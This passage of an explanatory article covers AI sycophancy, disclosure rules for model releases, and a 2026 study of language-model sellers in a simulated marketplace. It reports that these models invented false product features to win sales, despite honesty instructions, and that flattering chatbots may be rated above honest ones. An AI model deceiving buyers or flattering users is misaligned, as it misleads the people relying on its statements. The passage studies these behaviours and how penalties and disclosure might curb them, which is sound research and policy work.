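The answers would help show whether a company released a flattering version because of a measurement error or to meet a growth target. If it knew that version kept more subscribers and released it despite its testers' objections, the release would look more like a deliberate choice. Publishing the comparison would also make that choice riskier, since regulators, journalists and business customers could react to it.

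The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document what a model "is designed to optimise for" and to show regulators the documents on request. Some open models are exempt. The public doesn't see the documents, which protects legitimate trade secrets but leaves users dependent on regulators to ask the right questions.

A company required to publish its A/B test results might stop running tests that could embarrass it. Requiring it to disclose the weight it gives to "satisfaction" would achieve little if it could rename the same signal "helpfulness". A rule would be harder to evade if it made companies measure and report, for each major release, how both sycophancy and retention differed between the versions they tested. OpenAI published the sycophancy comparison for GPT-5 but not the retention comparison. No one has tested whether disclosure would change companies'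 behaviour.

### A penalty for dishonest sellers

A reputation system is meant to make honesty profitable without anyone having to prove that a particular statement is false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated online marketplace built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each seller was a language model that saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted how many of the features it added were false.

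The researchers first told the models to be honest, using six different wordings. When the models were also under pressure to win sales, 43–93% of the features they added were still false, compared with 82–99% without an honesty instruction. The most effective wording, which warned that dishonesty would damage the seller's reputation, reduced the rate to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only to 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

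The marketplace can't check every claim, so the penalty relies on complaints. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers see as up to five stars. After each round the seller loses

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the rate of complaints, τ is the rate the marketplace forgives, and c sets the overall severity. Forgiving some complaints protects honest sellers, since even satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so report fewer of their lies.

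In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. If c is 0.4 and 20% of buyers complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.23 of it, or just over one star, and a seller with half that reputation loses 0.14. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this system, but only 89–96% under the other penalties tested.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when, after a seller's score fell, the researchers told the model in a short note to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the rate of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two least honest models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, sellers began to lie again once their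 reputation recovered.

A generic note at the same moments had no effect, so the interruption alone didn't cause the improvement. Using the original instructions to explain the link between lies and sales also worked poorly. The models often reasoned about correcting themselves, but roughly half of the features they added were still false.

These models mostly didn't work out why they were losing money, at least within six rounds, though economic theory assumes that sellers will. A penalty may therefore work better on the people who run an AI seller than on the model itself, because they can change its instructions or replace it. A penalty can still protect buyers from a seller that never improves, because badly rated sellers attract fewer customers.

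This simulation is the only direct measurement here of how a penalty affects dishonesty, and the researchers chose how often its buyers complain. The scheme still worked when information was moderately worse, but it failed when misled buyers complained hardly more often than satisfied ones. Online shops can often avoid that problem because buyers can tell when they were misled, for example when a "waterproof" jacket leaks in the rain. But people may rate a chatbot that flatters them higher than one that gives honest advice, and a penalty based on their complaints would then punish the honest chatbot.
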